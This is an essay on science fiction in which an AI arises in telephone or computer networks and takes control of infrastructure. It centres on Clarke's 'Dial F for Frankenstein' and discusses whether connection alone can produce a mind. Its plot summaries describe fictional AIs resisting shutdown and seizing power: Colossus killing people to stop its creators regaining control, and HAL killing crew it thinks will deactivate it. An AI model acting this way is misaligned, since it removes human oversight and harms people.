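# Stories of AI that arises in communication networks and takes control of infrastructure

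## The kind of story and its model case

In a small group of science fiction stories, an artificial mind arises inside a telephone or computer network and then takes control of things people depend on, such as electric power, banking, transport and weapons. Writers have produced these stories since the 1940s. "Dial F for Frankenstein", a short story by the British writer Arthur C. Clarke that *Playboy* published in the mid-1960s, is perhaps the plainest example, because it has all the usual elements and almost nothing else.

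The story begins at 1:50 a.m. Greenwich time on 1 December 1975, when every telephone in the world rings at once. Communications satellites have by then joined the world's separate telephone systems into one. A group of engineers discuss what could have caused the ringing. A telephone exchange is a bank of switches that connects one line to another, and the engineers reason that a switch does much the same job as a neuron, a nerve cell that takes in signals from other cells and passes signals on. They conclude that the satellites have connected enough switches for the whole network to work as a brain, and they think the ringing was the newborn brain's cry of pain.

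The network in Arthur C. Clarke's story has no plan to take control. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes a plot summary by the technology reporter John Markoff, from the *New York Times* in 2009, in which the network "spontaneously acts like a newborn baby" and chaos follows as it "takes over financial, transportation and military systems". When it shows that it can operate weapons, the engineers decide to shut down the satellites, since without them the network would fall back into separate pieces. But the satellites have already stopped responding to ground control.

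For most of the story, nobody knows there is anything to oppose. By the time the engineers find out, their only remedy is to send a command to equipment the network already controls.

Sources give different dates for the publication of "Dial F for Frankenstein". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives January 1965 in its entry on AI, but January 1964 in its entry on computers and its account of the fiction in *Playboy*. The publisher's blurb on Audible also gives January 1964. History of Information gives 1961, but that date is the site's own, since the passage it quotes from Markoff is undated.

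January 1965 seems the most likely date for Clarke's story in *Playboy*. In ABAA's *The Eye & The Beatles Interview & Martin Luther King Interview* (ABAA is the American association of antiquarian booksellers), a bookseller offering the January, February and March 1965 issues lists Clarke among the contributors, but doesn't name his story or say which issue has it. This is weak evidence, but it describes actual copies, whereas a wrong date in one reference work can be copied into others. Post45's *The Playboy Fiction Index*, which Nora Shaalan compiled from the contents page of every issue, gives an issue date for each story and is the obvious place to check.

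The one-year difference somewhat affects how to read the story. According to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*, Clarke's vision of worldwide satellite telecommunications started to become real in 1964 with the launch of Syncom 3, the first communications satellite in geostationary orbit (one that stays above the same point on the equator). Clarke was writing before that launch if the earlier date is right, but if the later one is, his readers had just been able to watch the Tokyo Olympics via the satellite.

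The story's opening line originally gave the year as 1975. A reader quoted it with the year 2005 in a 2006 answer to merocet's *Help me find an old sci-fi short story*, a question on the forum Ask MetaFilter. Presumably someone had updated the date in a later version once 1975 had passed.

Publication in *Playboy* helped the story reach more readers. The magazine printed dozens of science fiction stories, and Post45 puts its readership at more than five million at its peak in the 1970s, far more than any literary magazine had. Clarke reprinted the story in his collection *The Wind from the Sun* (1972). Author Wars' *Dial F for Frankenstein*, a list of editions, also lists it in the anthology *Machines That Think* and, as late as 2019, in the British Library's *Menace of the Machine*. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, has named the story among his inspirations.

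### Five questions

The plot comes apart into five questions, and a reader can put the same five to any other story of this kind.

1. How does the intelligence arise? In Clarke it is an accident of connection. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States builds a defence computer deliberately, and the machine then goes beyond its design.
2. Where does it exist? Clarke's network is in every exchange and satellite, so there is no single room in which to switch it off. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the computer AM has a location, a vast underground complex, but it has killed everyone who might have attacked it except the five people it keeps inside to torture.
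3. How does it gain control? The telephone network reaches the banks and the weapons because people have already connected them to it. Colossus needs no such route, since its makers put it in command of the weapons.
4. What does it want? Clarke hardly says. A baby flails, and this baby flails with missiles. Colossus, on the other hand, has a definite aim, the prevention of war, and its makers gave it that aim.
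5. How do people respond? Clarke's engineers work out what has happened and try to cut the connection. Characters elsewhere rebel, as in Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), or live contentedly under the machine, as they mostly do in Isaac Asimov's stories about the giant computer Multivac.

The answers depend on each other less than one might expect. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer wakes up as unexpectedly as Clarke's telephone network does. It takes the name Mike, befriends a technician and helps the Moon's colonists win their freedom. Mike and the telephone network have nearly the same origin but opposite effects, so how a mind arises in a story has very little bearing on what it will do. Where the mind is located has more bearing on how people respond, because they can only disconnect something they can reach.

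### Three origins

On the question of how the intelligence arises, the stories fall into three groups.

In a waking-up story, a network or computer becomes a mind although nobody designed it to. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the idea as AI that emerges from data-processing systems once they are complex enough. Emergence means that a whole has a property none of its parts has, as when cars form a traffic jam though no single car is a jam. The encyclopedia's classic example is Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), in which people link all the computers in the universe and get something alarmingly greater than the sum of its parts. Clarke tells a similar story about the telephones of one planet.

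In a second group of stories, someone writes a program for a limited purpose, and it copies itself or extends its reach from machine to machine until it is everywhere. Clarke's story has no such programmer. Domino, in Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (1977), began as a utility for getting free telephone calls, and by the time of the novel it has become a self-aware overseer of the world's communications. Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is another novel of this type.

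In the remaining group of stories, people build a system for an important job and then put it in charge of that job. Colossus is the standard example. Asimov took a friendlier view of the same arrangement in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where machines run human society, mostly well. The decisive act in these stories is a government or other authority openly handing over control.

Many stories fit more than one of these categories. The authorities on Heinlein's Moon install Mike to run the catapult that launches grain towards Earth, then keep giving it more jobs and hardware until it wakes up, though nobody intended to create a mind. Ellison's AM starts as three military computers, one American, one Soviet and one Chinese, each of which becomes conscious before they link themselves together. It seems most useful to sort such cases by how the mind came about rather than by what the hardware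 was for, which puts Mike and AM with the waking-up stories. Colossus is harder to place. It too becomes self-aware in a way its builders had not foreseen, but it holds power because they gave it power, and the plot would change little without the waking-up.

That ambiguity is old. According to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, early writers tended to assume that a machine would become intelligent once engineers had solved the practical problems of building it. The Games Machine in A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Ā* (1945) does little more than assess job applicants and assign careers, yet it has a will of its own, which van Vogt apparently felt no need to explain. Many stories about purpose-built machines therefore also contain an unexplained awakening.

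### Why robots and HAL 9000 belong elsewhere

The robot revolt is the older and more familiar plot. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" to science fiction, artificial workers rise up and slaughter most of humanity, and in doing so lose the secret of how to make more of themselves. These robots have bodies, occupy particular places, and have to overpower people by force. Their revolt is a war, or a rising of servants against masters, driven by anger. Clarke's network has no grievance and fights nobody hand to hand. People have already arranged their lives around it, and it gains power over them when the services they rely on stop working as they should.

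HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a closer parallel. HAL runs the ship, and the crew depend on it much as a city depends on its power station. It comes to believe that their readiness to shut it down endangers the mission, and it kills most of them. The mechanism is similar, but the scale is smaller and escape is possible. HAL controls one vessel with a handful of people aboard, and the survivor ends the danger by deactivating it, which doesn't cut off anyone's electricity or telephone service on Earth. Even if the engineers had managed to disconnect Clarke's network, they would have cut the world's communications in doing so.

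A few works combine the types. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network starts the war and robots do much of the fighting. Only the network's role is much like Clarke's story.

### Terms

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that most science fiction writers would agree that a machine has to be self-aware to count as an AI. Engineers use the term far more loosely, for software that does things such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing a program, and they leave open whether the software is aware. None of the definitions below requires awareness.

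*Superintelligence* is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else falls well short. Multivac is superintelligent by the end of Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), where it has in effect become God. Clarke's telephone network probably does not qualify. It behaves like an infant, and it is dangerous because people have connected so much to it.

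An *AI takeover* is an outcome in which decisive control over what happens in the world passes from people to AI systems. Colossus achieves one. When its creators secretly try to regain control, it notices, kills enough people to end the attempt, and offers humanity a choice between peace under its rule and death. Two other stories about computers fall outside this definition. In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), computers serve a repressive elite, so people are still in charge. Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965), which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction classes as a plain foul-up story, follows a clerical error through one automated office after another, with dreadful consequences, but no machine is in control of anything.

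*Infrastructure* means the power, telephony, payment, transport and military command systems that a society depends on continuously. If card payments stop, shops start losing sales within minutes, while a library can close for a month without putting anyone in danger. A network can therefore have power over people even if all it has done is interfere with services.

*Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about robots rather than a network, but it has the clearest illustration of misalignment in the older fiction. The robots have orders to serve and obey, and to guard men from harm. Since nearly every activity carries some risk of injury, they manipulate people into giving up nearly all of them, and use medicine to make them happy about it. The robots work as built and bear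 no ill will, but the goal their creator wrote down differs from what he wanted.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. Asked for the cheapest train to Edinburgh on Friday, an agent would search the timetables, compare the fares, fill in the form and buy the ticket, while a system that only answers questions would describe how to look for one. Clarke's network does not fit the definition, because nobody gave it a task. Domino comes closer, because it started out with the task of placing telephone calls without paying for them.

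## How the stories followed real networks

Writers of these stories have usually taken the biggest communication system of their own day and imagined that it had a mind. Early writers used the telegraph, Clarke used the telephone system in the 1960s, and later writers used military computers, the internet and data centres. A few writers described a kind of network before it existed, and the stories sometimes influenced the real networks.

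### The telegraph and the thinking planet

Samuel Morse opened his telegraph line between Washington and Baltimore in 1844. In Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The House of the Seven Gables* (1851), a character compares the telegraph to a nervous system. Clifford Pyncheon, fleeing by train from the house where his cousin has just died, excitedly tells another passenger that electricity has turned the world of matter into a great nerve, and that "the round globe is a vast head, a brain, instinct with intelligence". The passenger replies that the telegraph is an excellent thing as long as speculators in cotton and politics don't get hold of it, and that it should help to catch bank robbers and murderers.

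Hawthorne gives the image to an overwrought man, and it is only a metaphor. In 1851 an operator at one end of the wire tapped out each message and another wrote it down, so the network could do nothing by itself. The passenger worries that the wrong people will control the telegraph.

Jules Verne came closer to a network of machines in *Paris in the Twentieth Century*, written in 1863 but not published until the 1990s. *Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000) describes the novel's calculating machines, which look like huge pianos. Banks work them from keyboards and connect them to facsimile machines, but they have no will of their own. Samuel Butler raised that possibility separately in *Erewhon* (1872), in chapters arguing that machines are evolving and may one day replace people. Decades passed before writers combined networked machines with machines that have a will of their own.

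Outside fiction, the idea of a thinking planet was mostly hopeful. In lectures and articles collected in *World Brain* (1938), H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia. Scholars would keep it up to date, and microfilm would let any library hold a copy. Wells hoped people who shared the same facts would find it easier to live in peace.

In *The Phenomenon of Man*, the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described the noosphere, a layer of thought around the Earth that would grow denser until human minds joined in a single consciousness at the "Omega Point". The book came out in 1955, after his death, because his superiors had refused to let him publish it. The physicist Frank Tipler later reworked the Omega Point. In his version, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the whole universe becomes a computer of almost infinite power.

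Peter Russell's book *The Global Brain* (1983) did much to popularize the phrase "global brain". Russell compared people to nerve cells and telecommunications to the connections between them. He thought something new might emerge as the world's population approached ten billion, which he took to be roughly the number of cells in a brain. In the 1990s Francis Heylighen, a researcher in Brussels, and his colleagues applied the idea to the World Wide Web. They suggested that links could grow stronger with frequent use, much as connections between nerve cells do.

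Wells, Teilhard and Russell describe a brain whose cells are people. Clarke's engineers count switches as the cells instead, and his network thinks without people. Changes in telephony probably made such a network easier to imagine. Operators had once connected every call by hand. Almon Strowger patented an automatic exchange in 1891, but callers in Britain could not dial long-distance calls themselves until 1958, a few years before Clarke wrote his story.

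### "The Machine Stops"

E. M. Forster published his novella "The Machine Stops" in 1909, when people still made most telephone calls through an operator. In his future, people live underground, each alone in a hexagonal cell. The Machine supplies food, air, light, music, medical treatment and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, a lecturer, has thousands of acquaintances and almost never meets any of them. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, begs her to visit him. He has climbed to the surface without permission, and the Machine's repair system, the Mending Apparatus, has dragged him back.

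People begin to worship the Machine, which no one alive fully understands, and it slowly breaks down. Strange noises spoil the music, the bathwater starts to stink, and then beds fail to appear when people call for them. Residents complain to a committee and learn that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. They get used to each fault. Then communication stops, the air and light fail, and Vashti and Kuno die with the people around them. A few exiles on the surface survive to begin again.

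Franklin considers Forster's "The Machine Stops" the first masterpiece among stories about machines that displace people, and he describes the Machine as making all of humanity's decisions. That seems slightly overstated, because a committee issues the announcements and Forster gives almost no sign that the Machine wants anything or has turned against anyone. His story shows how infrastructure can hold power over people without an artificial mind.

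Later magazine writers imagined machine minds that weren't connected to infrastructure. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), an atom-powered metal brain builds an army of 300-foot robots because it isn't connected to anything it could use instead.

### Exchanges and defence computers

In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", which *Astounding* printed in March 1946, every home has a "logic", a screen and keyboard connected to central machines that hold all knowledge and recorded television. Families use their logics to look things up, talk to each other and run their charge accounts. One logic, Joe, somehow develops initiative and starts giving people whatever answers they ask for. The US Army had shown ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to the press only that February, so Leinster can hardly have modelled the logics on it. He was extending the telephone and television.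 His narrator says that Joe "ain't like one of these ambitious robots you read about", which suggests that the murderous machine was already a cliché.

Few writers took up Leinster's network at the time. According to Franklin, fiction in the 1940s and 1950s pictured the computer either as a brain small enough to fit in a robot's skull or as an immense, isolated mass of panels and vacuum tubes. The second picture was close to the truth, since most computers of the period stood alone. Such a machine could rule only if people carried out its orders.

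During the Cold War, military command systems began to connect computers to weapons. In 1958 the US Air Force began operating SAGE, an air-defence system whose computers received radar data over telephone lines and helped guide fighter aircraft towards their targets. *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), *Colossus* (1966) and "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) followed within a decade.

Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, explains that the machine Colossus is meant to end the fear that a small human error could start a nuclear war. In the film version (1970), Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart almost as soon as it starts up, and when officials cut the link between the two, it looks for other routes through the world's networks. ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network and the main ancestor of the internet, had connected its first four computers only months before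 the film came out. Few people had heard of it, and the film-makers were more likely thinking of ordinary communication lines.

The fear of error had some basis. Franklin writes that malfunctions and mistakes at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, had almost started a nuclear war on numerous occasions, and he connects their disclosure with the film *WarGames* (1983). "Almost" is a strong word for at least the best-known case. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live warning system, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. The officers could overrule the computer, whereas the makers of Colossus have given up that power.

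### Time-sharing, the internet and the cloud

Time-sharing, which spread during the 1960s, let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, often over a telephone line. Networks such as ARPANET then began to connect the computers themselves, and programs that travel between computers became common in fiction. Examples from this period include David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) and the two 1977 novels about Domino and P-1.

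Most of the dates are too early for computer viruses to have caused this change. Gerrold's book describes a program, VIRUS, that dials other computers and copies itself into them, and Brunner's has a "tapeworm" loose in a national network. Ordinary computer owners began to encounter real viruses only in the 1980s, and researchers at Xerox who built programs that moved between machines took the name "worm" from Brunner. A test program, Creeper, had moved around ARPANET in 1971, but hardly anyone outside the field knew of it. Real viruses and worms later made the idea familiar. After the Morris worm disabled thousands of machines on the early internet in 1988, novelists no longer had to explain how a program could spread by itself.

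In *Body, Mind, Soul-The 'Cyborg Effect'*, a master's thesis on AI in science fiction, Lucas (2002) attributes much of what changed after 1980 to the personal computer. He has in mind works such as William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999), where the boundary between real and virtual worlds blurs. Home computers must have helped readers feel at ease with such settings, but they can't be the whole explanation, because an artificial mind can't leave a computer that isn't connected to anything. Franklin points out that most of the important action in Gibson's trilogy happens in cyberspace, the shared world inside the network.

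By the mid-1990s millions of households were going online, and the Japanese television series *Serial Experiments Lain* (1998) follows a withdrawn schoolgirl who explores the network from her bedroom. Lain receives an email from a classmate who has killed herself and who claims to live on in the Wired, the series' version of the internet. A designer has hidden his own mind in the Wired's latest communication protocol, and he wants to connect everyone to it without any device. Lain turns out to be something like software in a human body. One episode refers to the American writer Douglas Rushkoff and the theory that the Earth might wake up once enough people are connected, an idea Hawthorne had used as a metaphor a century and a half earlier.

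The *Terminator* films show the same history unusually clearly, because over thirty years the film-makers kept Skynet's hostility much the same but updated its technology roughly in line with the real world. In the 1984 film, Skynet is a defence computer that the military has connected to everything. By *Terminator 3* (2003), it is software spread across civilian computers, with no core to destroy. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), it is about to be released as an operating system for phones and other devices.

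Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006, and fiction about such cloud services soon followed. In William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011), a program for improving people's emails escapes control inside a large internet company, where it runs on the data centres and staff act on the messages it rewrites. AI agents are too recent to have much of a storytelling tradition, and much of the writing about them so far consists of scenarios offered as forecasts, such as *AI 2027* (2025).

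### Friendly machines, and stories from other languages

In other stories, a machine takes charge and rules well. In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), a benevolent intelligence leaves humanity because people are stagnating under its care. Asimov defended machine rule for decades. In "The Life and Times of MULTIVAC", which *The New York Times* commissioned in 1975, he asks whether a rebellion against a ruling computer would be desirable at all. In Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976), computers take over in secret, and according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the novel presents this as not necessarily a bad thing.

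The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who later won a Nobel Prize, went further in *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), published under the name Olof Johannesson. The book is a history of the world written in the far future, apparently by a computer, and its narrator regards human beings as a stage evolution needed to produce computers. People hand over more and more of their affairs because computers manage them better. Then the whole system breaks down, and most of humanity dies because nobody can feed a city without it. The survivors rebuild the computers so that the machines can look after themselves. The catastrophe resembles Forster's, but the historian draws the opposite lesson, that the machines had depended too much on people.

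In Japan, Shinichi Hoshi wrote about a telephone network a few years after Clarke did. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) describes his *Voice Net* (1970), in which an AI made up of the telephone networks in buildings recommends things to people and runs an economy of ratings, and compares it to life on the internet. In a much darker Soviet novel, *World Soul* (1964) by Mikhail Emtsev and Eremei Parnov, a supercomputer uploads everyone's identities and then downloads them scrambled, so that people no longer know who they are.

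Fear was only one response to a worldwide network, even in the 1960s. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* examines films, animation, literature and games, and finds AI portrayed as a supporter, a companion and sometimes an equal partner. But the study covers all kinds of AI, and its findings probably reflect friendly robots more than networks.

### Explanations besides the hardware

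Cybernetics, the study of how systems govern themselves through feedback, partly explains why writers thought a network could have a mind. New equipment doesn't explain this. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cybernetics* dates the word to 1947, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener coined it after he and others had noticed the same problems in electrical engineering and in the study of nerves. Cybernetics gave writers one vocabulary for brains and machines. Frank Herbert took much of the terminology in *Destination: Void* (1966), a novel about building a conscious machine, from one of Wiener's books. Many who wrote about cybernetics also held that a human mind is only a complicated system of this kind, and anyone who believes that has little reason to deny a mind to some other complicated system.

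Telephone monopolies may also have influenced these stories, though the evidence is thinner. Until 1984 most Americans got their telephone service from one company, AT&T, and in Britain the Post Office ran nearly all of it until 1981, so customers who disliked the network had no alternative. In the comedy *The President's Analyst* (1967), the villain is the telephone company, which plans to put a telephone in every person's head and whose executives turn out to be machines. I hesitate to read the same complaint into Clarke, whose engineers have no objection to their network until it becomes conscious.

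Surveillance became a common theme later. Franklin finds that films outside science fiction often present computers as the tools of an all-seeing state, as in *The Net* (1995), where conspirators in government erase a woman's identity from every record, and *Enemy of the State* (1998). People are still in command in both films. Such films showed audiences how much a network could find out about them. The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) then made the surveillance system itself intelligent.

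Hipple gives more weight to religion. He argues that people tend to submit to any power that seems supernatural, and that science fiction explores this by giving such power to machines. His most compact example is Fredric Brown's "Answer", in which someone asks the newly connected computers whether there is a God, and they reply that there is one now. When a man leaps for the switch, lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. In the original *Star Trek* series (1966–1969), whole societies worship computers such as Landru and Vaal until Captain Kirk stops it.

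Hipple also shows how widely the question of thinking machines had spread by then. The 22-page manual for Dr. Nim, a plastic toy of the mid-1960s that played a simple game with falling marbles, included several pages on whether machines can think. Hipple's argument explains the obedience in these stories well, but the networks less well. In *Star Trek*, Landru and Vaal are single machines that each rule one society, which was enough to make the show's point about worship.

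*AI Narratives* (2020), a collection of essays edited by Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon, starts with the intelligent machines in Homer. Cave and Dihal had earlier surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears about AI they found into four pairs. One pair is the hope of dominance, or power over others through AI, and the fear that the AI will rise up. Colossus fits that pair closely, as do many fictional robots. If the fear is that old, networks mainly changed how a machine in a story could rise up.

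### How common network-born AI is

No published count seems to separate AI that arises in a network from AI that only uses one. The closest is by Osawa and colleagues, who chose 115 fictional AIs dating from 1912 to 2019, working with critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction authors. They scored each AI on features such as consciousness, learning, human shape and connection to a network, then used a statistical procedure to group similar ones.

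| Period | Human | Buddy | Infrastructure | Machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912–1945 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 1946–1995 | 32 | 19 | 14 | 9 | 74 |
| 1996–2019 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 29 |
| All years | 46 | 26 | 25 | 18 | 115 |

The human group consists mostly of humanoid robots. It is nearly twice the size of the infrastructure group, which includes Skynet and *Neuromancer*'s Wintermute. "Buddy" means a conscious helper such as HAL 9000, and "machine" means a device with little intelligence. After 1995, the infrastructure group outnumbers the human group 11 to 7, which fits the spread of the internet.

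These figures may underrepresent very common types of AI, because the experts chose works for variety and influence and preferred the original where several AIs were alike. All but eight of the works first appeared in Japan or the United States. The earliest infrastructure AI in the set is Hoshi's, from 1970, so Clarke's telephone network is evidently missing from that group. The label also covers far more than minds that arose in networks. For example, it includes Skynet, which people built on purpose.

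Films lean further towards robots. Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021), in *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, examined 134 popular films and found 108 distinct robots, including AI without a single body. Of these, 74 were humanoid. The other 34 included R2-D2 and several robotic dogs, so fewer than 34 were bodiless AI. Nearly all the films were in English, and the researchers regret leaving out most Japanese animation, where *Lain* would have counted. Film-makers may prefer humanoid robots because actors can play them.

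In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) divide 113 films differently, by whether the AI is an individual or a system and whether it works for or against humanity. Clarke's network would be a system against humanity, in the same class as any purpose-built machine that rules people badly. Based on the evidence from Osawa and colleagues, at most about a fifth of notable fictional AIs are network-born, and the true share is probably much smaller.

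## Whether connection alone can produce a mind

Clarke's engineers conclude that the telephone network has woken up because it now has enough switches. Their reasoning depends on the threshold premise, the assumption that a mind appears once enough switches or computers are connected. Written out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. A brain is a very large number of simple switches, its neurons, with connections between them.
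2. A brain has a mind because it has enough switches and enough connections.
3. A telephone or computer network can have more switches than a brain.
4. Therefore a large enough network can become a mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute a premise. Few people would now dispute that a network can have more switches than a brain has neurons. The premise that a brain has a mind because it has enough connected neurons is much weaker, since part of the human brain has plenty of them and seems to contribute almost nothing to consciousness. Treating a neuron as a switch is also a simplification, and researchers disagree about how much it leaves out.

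### How authors vary the premise

In *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, Heinlein states most openly the idea that connection alone can produce a mind. The narrator, a computer technician, says that the human brain has about ten billion neurons, and that the computer, Mike, woke up after the authorities had given him one and a half times as many electronic equivalents. He adds that psychologists expect any brain with enough paths between its parts to become self-aware, and he can't see why it should matter what the paths are made of. Yet the computer never answers as Mike again after Earth attacks the Moon, though it goes on doing its routine work, and the narrator doesn't find out why.

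In Brown's "Answer", throwing a single switch is enough to produce a mind, which is ready by the first question. Nobody has programmed it or taught it anything. The story is about a page long and works as a dark joke, so it would be unfair to expect it to explain how the mind arises.

In *Ghost in the Shell*, Mamoru Oshii's 1995 film of Masamune Shirow's manga, government officials commission a program called the Puppet Master for espionage and for manipulating people through computer networks. It becomes aware of itself while travelling through them, describes itself as a living thing born in a sea of information, and asks for political asylum. Its awareness apparently comes from what it has encountered in the networks rather than from the number of connections they contain.

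Robert J. Sawyer's "WWW" trilogy, which began with *Wake* in 2009, comes closest to Clarke, though connection only begins the mind's development. An intelligence called Webmind forms in the World Wide Web out of stray data packets that never expire. Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012) describes the turning point, when the Chinese government cuts off an enormous part of the internet to hide an incident from the rest of the world and the half-formed mind feels the cut as a shock. Webmind still has much to learn, and a teenage girl who can see the Web's structure through an implant teaches it language.

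Other novelists also require something extra. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, an AI in Greg Bear's *Queen of Angels* (1990) becomes conscious through the machine equivalent of shattering disappointment. In Roger Zelazny's "Home Is the Hangman" (1975), operators who have a close mental link with a robot accidentally kill someone with it, and its self-awareness grows from their guilt. Neither author explains how disappointment or guilt could do this, but both at least recognise that something has to happen to a machine besides getting bigger.

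The stories also differ on how abruptly a mind arises. Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, asks whether consciousness works like a switch or a dial, and finds scientists divided in the same way. Some hold that it begins at a tipping point in the development of brains and that simpler creatures certainly lack it, while others hold that every living thing has some degree of it. Clarke's and Brown's stories depend on consciousness working like a switch. If it worked like a dial, the world's telephones would have been faintly aware for decades, and the network would not have become conscious on a particular night.

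### Counting the parts

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who has spent decades looking for the brain processes behind consciousness, did the engineers' calculation with real figures. Slate reports that he multiplied several billion computers by the hundreds of millions of transistors in each and got about 10^18 transistors. A human brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, so the internet had a thousand times as many transistors as a brain has synapses. In *A Neuroscientist's Radical Theory of How Networks Become Conscious*, an interview with Keim (2013), Koch used larger numbers, 10 billion computers with a couple of billion transistors each, and got a ratio of ten thousand.

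These sums show that the parts are numerous, but it is unclear whether they are comparable. A transistor is either on or off and responds to a few others. A neuron may respond to thousands, and its connections change with use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described a 1992 workshop on thinking machines. A minority there thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally assume, in which case computers might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten million because they rest on different assumptions about how much one neuron does.

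The number of parts in a network is a poor guide to whether it has a mind. Of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, point out that people who lose part or nearly all of it to a stroke walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but don't complain of being any less conscious. The mind seems to depend on some of the remaining 17 billion or so neurons. Heinlein's Mike, with about 15 billion, is close to that figure only by coincidence. The cerebellum is the best evidence against the threshold premise, because it is made of the same material as the rest of the brain and has four times as many neurons. But its circuits are small modules that handle their inputs largely independently of one another, whereas regions of the cerebral cortex specialise and also interact constantly.

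### What brains have besides connections

When Slate asked the philosopher Daniel Dennett about Koch's idea, he agreed that the internet was made of the right kind of stuff, with the right sort of connectivity, to be the physical basis of a planetary mind. But he thought it extremely unlikely that the internet would have any sort of consciousness. He said that connections in brains are highly organised for particular purposes, and that human brains have design features that even chimpanzee brains lack. People built the internet to move data, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it shared enough of those features to be conscious.

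The physicist Sean Carroll gave Slate a similar answer. He thought the internet could have the computing capacity of a conscious brain, but real brains have been through millions of generations of natural selection, and he saw no comparable process that would lead the internet to consciousness. Koch himself admitted that he was not worried about the possibility.

This objection is strong against an accidental awakening but weaker against machine minds in general, because deliberate design can organise a network for a purpose, as evolution can. Matthews describes a proposal by biologists and philosophers that "unlimited associative learning" is a sign that an animal lineage has become conscious. This is the ability to form new, open-ended combinations of things sensed and to learn from them. They find it in bees and octopuses as well as in vertebrates. They think machines might one day have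 it too, but only if a conscious designer had specified it.

The word "emergence" is often used in place of an explanation of how connection would produce a mind. In his 2007 essay "The Futility of Emergence", the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that calling intelligence an emergent product of neurons explains nothing. He suggested deleting "emergent" from the sentence "human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" and asking whether any information is lost, then putting "magical" in its place and asking whether the sentence explains any less. A useful account would describe which interactions produce which behaviour, so that one could make predictions from it.

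Yudkowsky's complaint applies to Clarke's engineers, who can't explain why this number of switches was enough or predict what the network will do next. But it doesn't show that emergence never happens. Traffic engineers can explain how a jam emerges from the spacing of the cars and drivers' reaction times, but nobody has a comparable explanation of how telephone exchanges could produce a mind.

Tim Berners-Lee, who named Clarke's story as an inspiration, was doubtful about his own invention, the Web. In a speech at MIT (Berners-Lee, 1995), he compared the numbers of Web documents, people in the world and neurons in a brain. All three can form connections freely. He said that neurons work as an integrated team "on a good day", people do so in parts, and Web documents just sit there. He expected the documents to start moving and interacting before long, and asked his audience whether they would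 bet much money on the documents making sense as a whole.

### Integrated information theory and the internet

Koch based his remarks on integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. Tononi started from the features that any experience seems to have and tried to work out what a physical system would need in order to have them. The theory's central quantity, Φ (phi), is roughly a measure of how much the parts of a system constrain each other's past and future states beyond what they would do separately. A heap of sand has a Φ of zero because nothing is lost if you divide it. According to IIT, a system with more Φ has more consciousness.

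Under IIT, even a well-connected network may not be conscious, because the theory's exclusion rule says that among overlapping systems only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Tononi and Koch illustrate this with five small circuits that interact weakly. Each circuit has a Φ of 0.19, while the larger system they form has only 0.03, so under IIT each circuit has a tiny experience and the larger system has none. Similarly, two people in conversation influence each other far less than the neurons inside either head do, so they don't form a third mind.

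It is hard to see why the internet should be an exception. The parts of one computer exchange signals billions of times a second, while two computers on different continents exchange a few messages now and then. In the interview with Keim, Koch himself noted that computers on the internet break messages into packets and share the lines, so any two of them are connected only in brief bursts, whereas the connections in a brain are permanent. He still maintained that on his version of the idea it feels like something to be the internet. That is hard to reconcile with his use of exclusion, in the same interview, to explain why America isn't conscious.

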